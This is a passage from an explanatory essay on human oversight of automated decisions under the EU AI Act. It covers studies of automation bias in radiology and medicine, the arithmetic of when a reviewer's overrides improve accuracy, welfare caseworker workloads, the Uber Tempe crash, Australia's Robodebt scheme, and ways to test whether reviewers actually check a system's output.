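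It also matters whether the two checkers see each other's answers, because a second checker who knows what the first decided may simply agree. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. The law lets governments waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match could do the most harm in those areas.

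None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that amendments postponing them took effect six days earlier. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes, which include welfare claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

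### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how well specialists notice a machine's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

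| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Since 70 percent of the suggestions were right, the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as the suggestions alone.

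Real systems are wrong much less often than this, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The comparison also does not show how well they would have read the same images unaided. Some wrong ratings would have made no difference to a patient, because the two lowest ratings both mean nothing looks like cancer. A 2026 experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoids that problem by grouping ratings according to what doctors would do next.

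Experience seems to protect people against some errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers correctly saw nothing unusual in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three readers, though.

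A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. If the effect is real, a caseworker might look less carefully at claims the system has not flagged.

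The Act's remedy is awareness, which may not be enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some then received AI suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not stop the errors from affecting the doctors' reasoning.

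### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Let e be the share of its outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 percent of the wrong suggestions and wrongly changed 17.7 percent of the right ones. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy if the system were wrong more than 28 percent of the time, and reduce it if the system were wrong less often. People would probably defer more to a better system, so both rates would change, but reviewers still have to become more selective about which suggestions they override as the system improves.

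This helps to explain the finding that adding a person tends to help when the person is better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI is better. In one example from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. If the people using the AI corrected half of its mistakes, they must also have changed almost a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

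In the other task, identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI scored 90. The AI alone was wrong 27 percent of the time, so people working with it must have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes to reach 90. They presumably knew enough about birds to tell when it was wrong.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI and drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. With access to AI, the average person did better than about 70 percent of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

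AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another family checked more. This evidence on human oversight therefore depends partly on automated judgments, and the researchers acknowledge that different models may make the same errors.

Medicine provides the strongest evidence of benefit. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors performing colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when software pointed out suspicious spots, and in 40.4 percent without it. The Swedish mammography trial also supports using people and AI together, since radiologists found more cancers with AI while doing less reading. But neither trial had a group in which AI worked alone. The trials show that AI can help doctors find disease, but not that doctors can catch the AI's mistakes, which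 Article 14 relies on people to do.

Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A doctor can quickly check a marked spot, but checking a diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. In a trial of difficult written cases, 50 doctors scored 76 percent with the AI model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Nobody tested why the doctors gained so little, so this explanation is still a guess.

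Averages also count all errors equally. If a caseworker delays ten valid claims by a day but prevents one family from losing its home, the system becomes less accurate but probably produces better results overall. The office can show this only if it records how serious the errors are as well as how many there are.

### Seconds for each claim

Suppose 5 percent of the welfare system's recommendations are wrong. A caseworker who spends three minutes on a claim corrects 60 percent of those mistakes and wrongly overrides 1 percent of the right recommendations. Her override rate should be

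ec + (1 − e)f = (0.05 × 0.60) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0395

or about 4 percent. The last column below shows how many overrides a seven-hour day should produce if she checks every claim that carefully.

| Claims an hour | Time for each | Claims a day | Expected overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 140 | 6 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 420 | 17 |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 840 | 33 |
| 600 | 6 seconds | 4,200 | 166 |

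If an office gives a caseworker 120 claims an hour and she overrides the system on only two in a day, either the system is far better than anyone thought or she is not checking properly. Reading the day's 840 claims properly would take six caseworkers.

A caseworker can have a normal override rate without checking carefully. One who rejected 33 recommendations a day at random would have the expected rate but would catch only about two of the day's 42 mistakes.

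A more accurate system is harder to oversee. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the same caseworker would correct fewer than one wrong recommendation per 1,000 claims and wrongly change about ten correct ones. She would also go for days without seeing an error, and people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

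The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 12 feet from her.

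The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

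The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term *moral crumple zone* for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The term fits Vasquez only in part. She had a brake pedal, and a driver watching the road might well have stopped in time, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly, and had chosen to disable the emergency braking, delay the software's reaction and have her work without a colleague. Those decisions made her attention the last safeguard, but she was the only one convicted.

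Doctors may soon face similar cases. Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argued that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He expected that rules like Article 14 could therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let the agency and its supplier pass the blame to a junior employee.

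Green wanted the main check to happen earlier, before a government agency uses an algorithm for serious decisions. The agency would have to justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. It would make the justification public and need approval through a democratic process before going ahead. Adding a reviewer would not make an untrustworthy algorithm acceptable.

Australia's Robodebt scheme supports him, though it at first seems to support the opposite view. From 2016 the government used an automated system to compare welfare recipients' records with their annual income and demand repayment of supposed overpayments. As at the Post Office, people had to prove they did not owe the money. Constantino notes that a court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government had relied on the system without having people check its results. He thinks proper oversight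 might have prevented much of the harm.

But the system spread a year's income evenly across the year, which is wrong for anyone whose earnings vary. A caseworker checking debts one at a time, with only the same annual figures, could not have found the error. Someone who examined the method before the scheme began could have found it, and that one check would have covered every debt.

Under Article 14, oversight should deal in particular with risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, documentation and security. A defender of the Act can therefore reply that oversight is not meant to make up for a bad system. That answers part of Green's objection, if regulators enforce the other requirements. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is harder to answer, because Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch.

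In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that case-by-case judgement can do something an advance review can't, because experienced people notice morally important details that nobody could have written into a rule. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to shoot. A caseworker might recognise that a claimant's circumstances fit none of the boxes on the form. Wood and Rebera agree with Green that putting someone "in the loop" does not ensure that the person can intervene.

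The two approaches can work together. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American courts should check whether an agency has audited its AI properly, which would give agencies a reason to audit it well. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so its cost need not grow with the caseload. Caseworkers would then have more time for unusual claims.

Holding the reviewer responsible can be reasonable. Dratsch told RSNA, a radiologists' society, that people may rely less on a machine if they feel accountable for their own decisions. That is a reason to hold a caseworker responsible for reading the file, but only if the office has given her time to read it.

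### Testing the reviewers

A regulator could ask the office to complete a checklist showing that it has trained its staff and installed a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while proper experiments are expensive to run in every setting. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

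*Planted errors* avoid this difficulty, as they do when a software team measures an automated judge. Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The welfare office could similarly mix false recommendations into the caseworker's queue and remove any she approves before they affect anyone. It would need a fair number of them, because if she caught 12 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow that range to about 50 to 69 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or she may learn to spot only the fakes.

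Approval times are easier to collect. If a reviewer approves a 20-page claim in four seconds, she has not read it. A long approval time doesn't show that she read it carefully, since she may have been doing something else. If an office punished fast approvals, reviewers would soon take longer to approve claims, whether or not they read them more carefully.

The office could also record her judgement before showing her the AI's, then let her change it. Suppose she changed 30 answers to match the system's, and a senior colleague later found that the system had been right in only 15 of those cases. Her changes would not have improved her accuracy overall. The office would also learn how accurate she and the system are separately, which it needs to know before deciding whether to combine them. This method takes as long as working without AI, so a busy office might use it only on a random sample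 of cases.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports a study of trainee radiologists who rated mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the AI had detected something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI. A reviewer may therefore become surer of an answer without looking at the evidence again.

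For the most serious decisions, such as cutting off a family's income, the office can require written reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that approval alone cannot be distinguished from a rubber stamp. The official should also record what would have changed the decision, in a form that someone else can test. An inspector cannot test "I agree with the recommendation", but can test "I refused because there was no proof of address, and would have approved the claim with a tenancy agreement". The inspector could look for the agreement in the file, or give the official a similar claim that includes one and see whether she approves it.

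Overrides need the same scrutiny as approvals. Lumbroso cites a study of Virginia judges whose departures from risk scores followed a racial pattern, even among defendants with the same scores. Nobody had required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers analysed many sentencing decisions together.

### What a reviewer needs

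The caseworker first needs time, which the office can give her by assigning her fewer claims. Wood and Rebera treat good judgement as a finite resource. If she can examine 140 of the day's 840 claims properly, she might take the 100 with the most serious consequences and 40 chosen at random, because the system may be wrong about claims it classifies as routine. The other 700 would go through without proper human review, and the office should say so instead of having her click "approve" on each one.

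She also needs information that did not come from the AI. If the AI misread a payslip, its summary will repeat the mistake, so she has to see the payslip itself. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Lumbroso also cites an experiment in which sources that people could check helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

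She also needs skill, which may decline if the AI does most of the work, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Regular practice on claims without AI would help her keep it.

Article 26 requires the office to give the overseer authority, but that means little if her manager questions every decision to override the system and never questions an approval. An overseer who has to explain only her disagreements will soon find reasons to agree. The office could ask her to explain a random sample of both overrides and approvals, and let her suspend the system's use for a type of claim when she sees the same mistake repeatedly.

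Finally, the human reviewer's mistakes must differ from the machine's. If both judge claims from the same form, and the form does not ask about unpaid care for a relative, both will wrongly refuse the same carers, however long she spends on each claim. She may find the error if she telephones the claimant and asks what the form left out.
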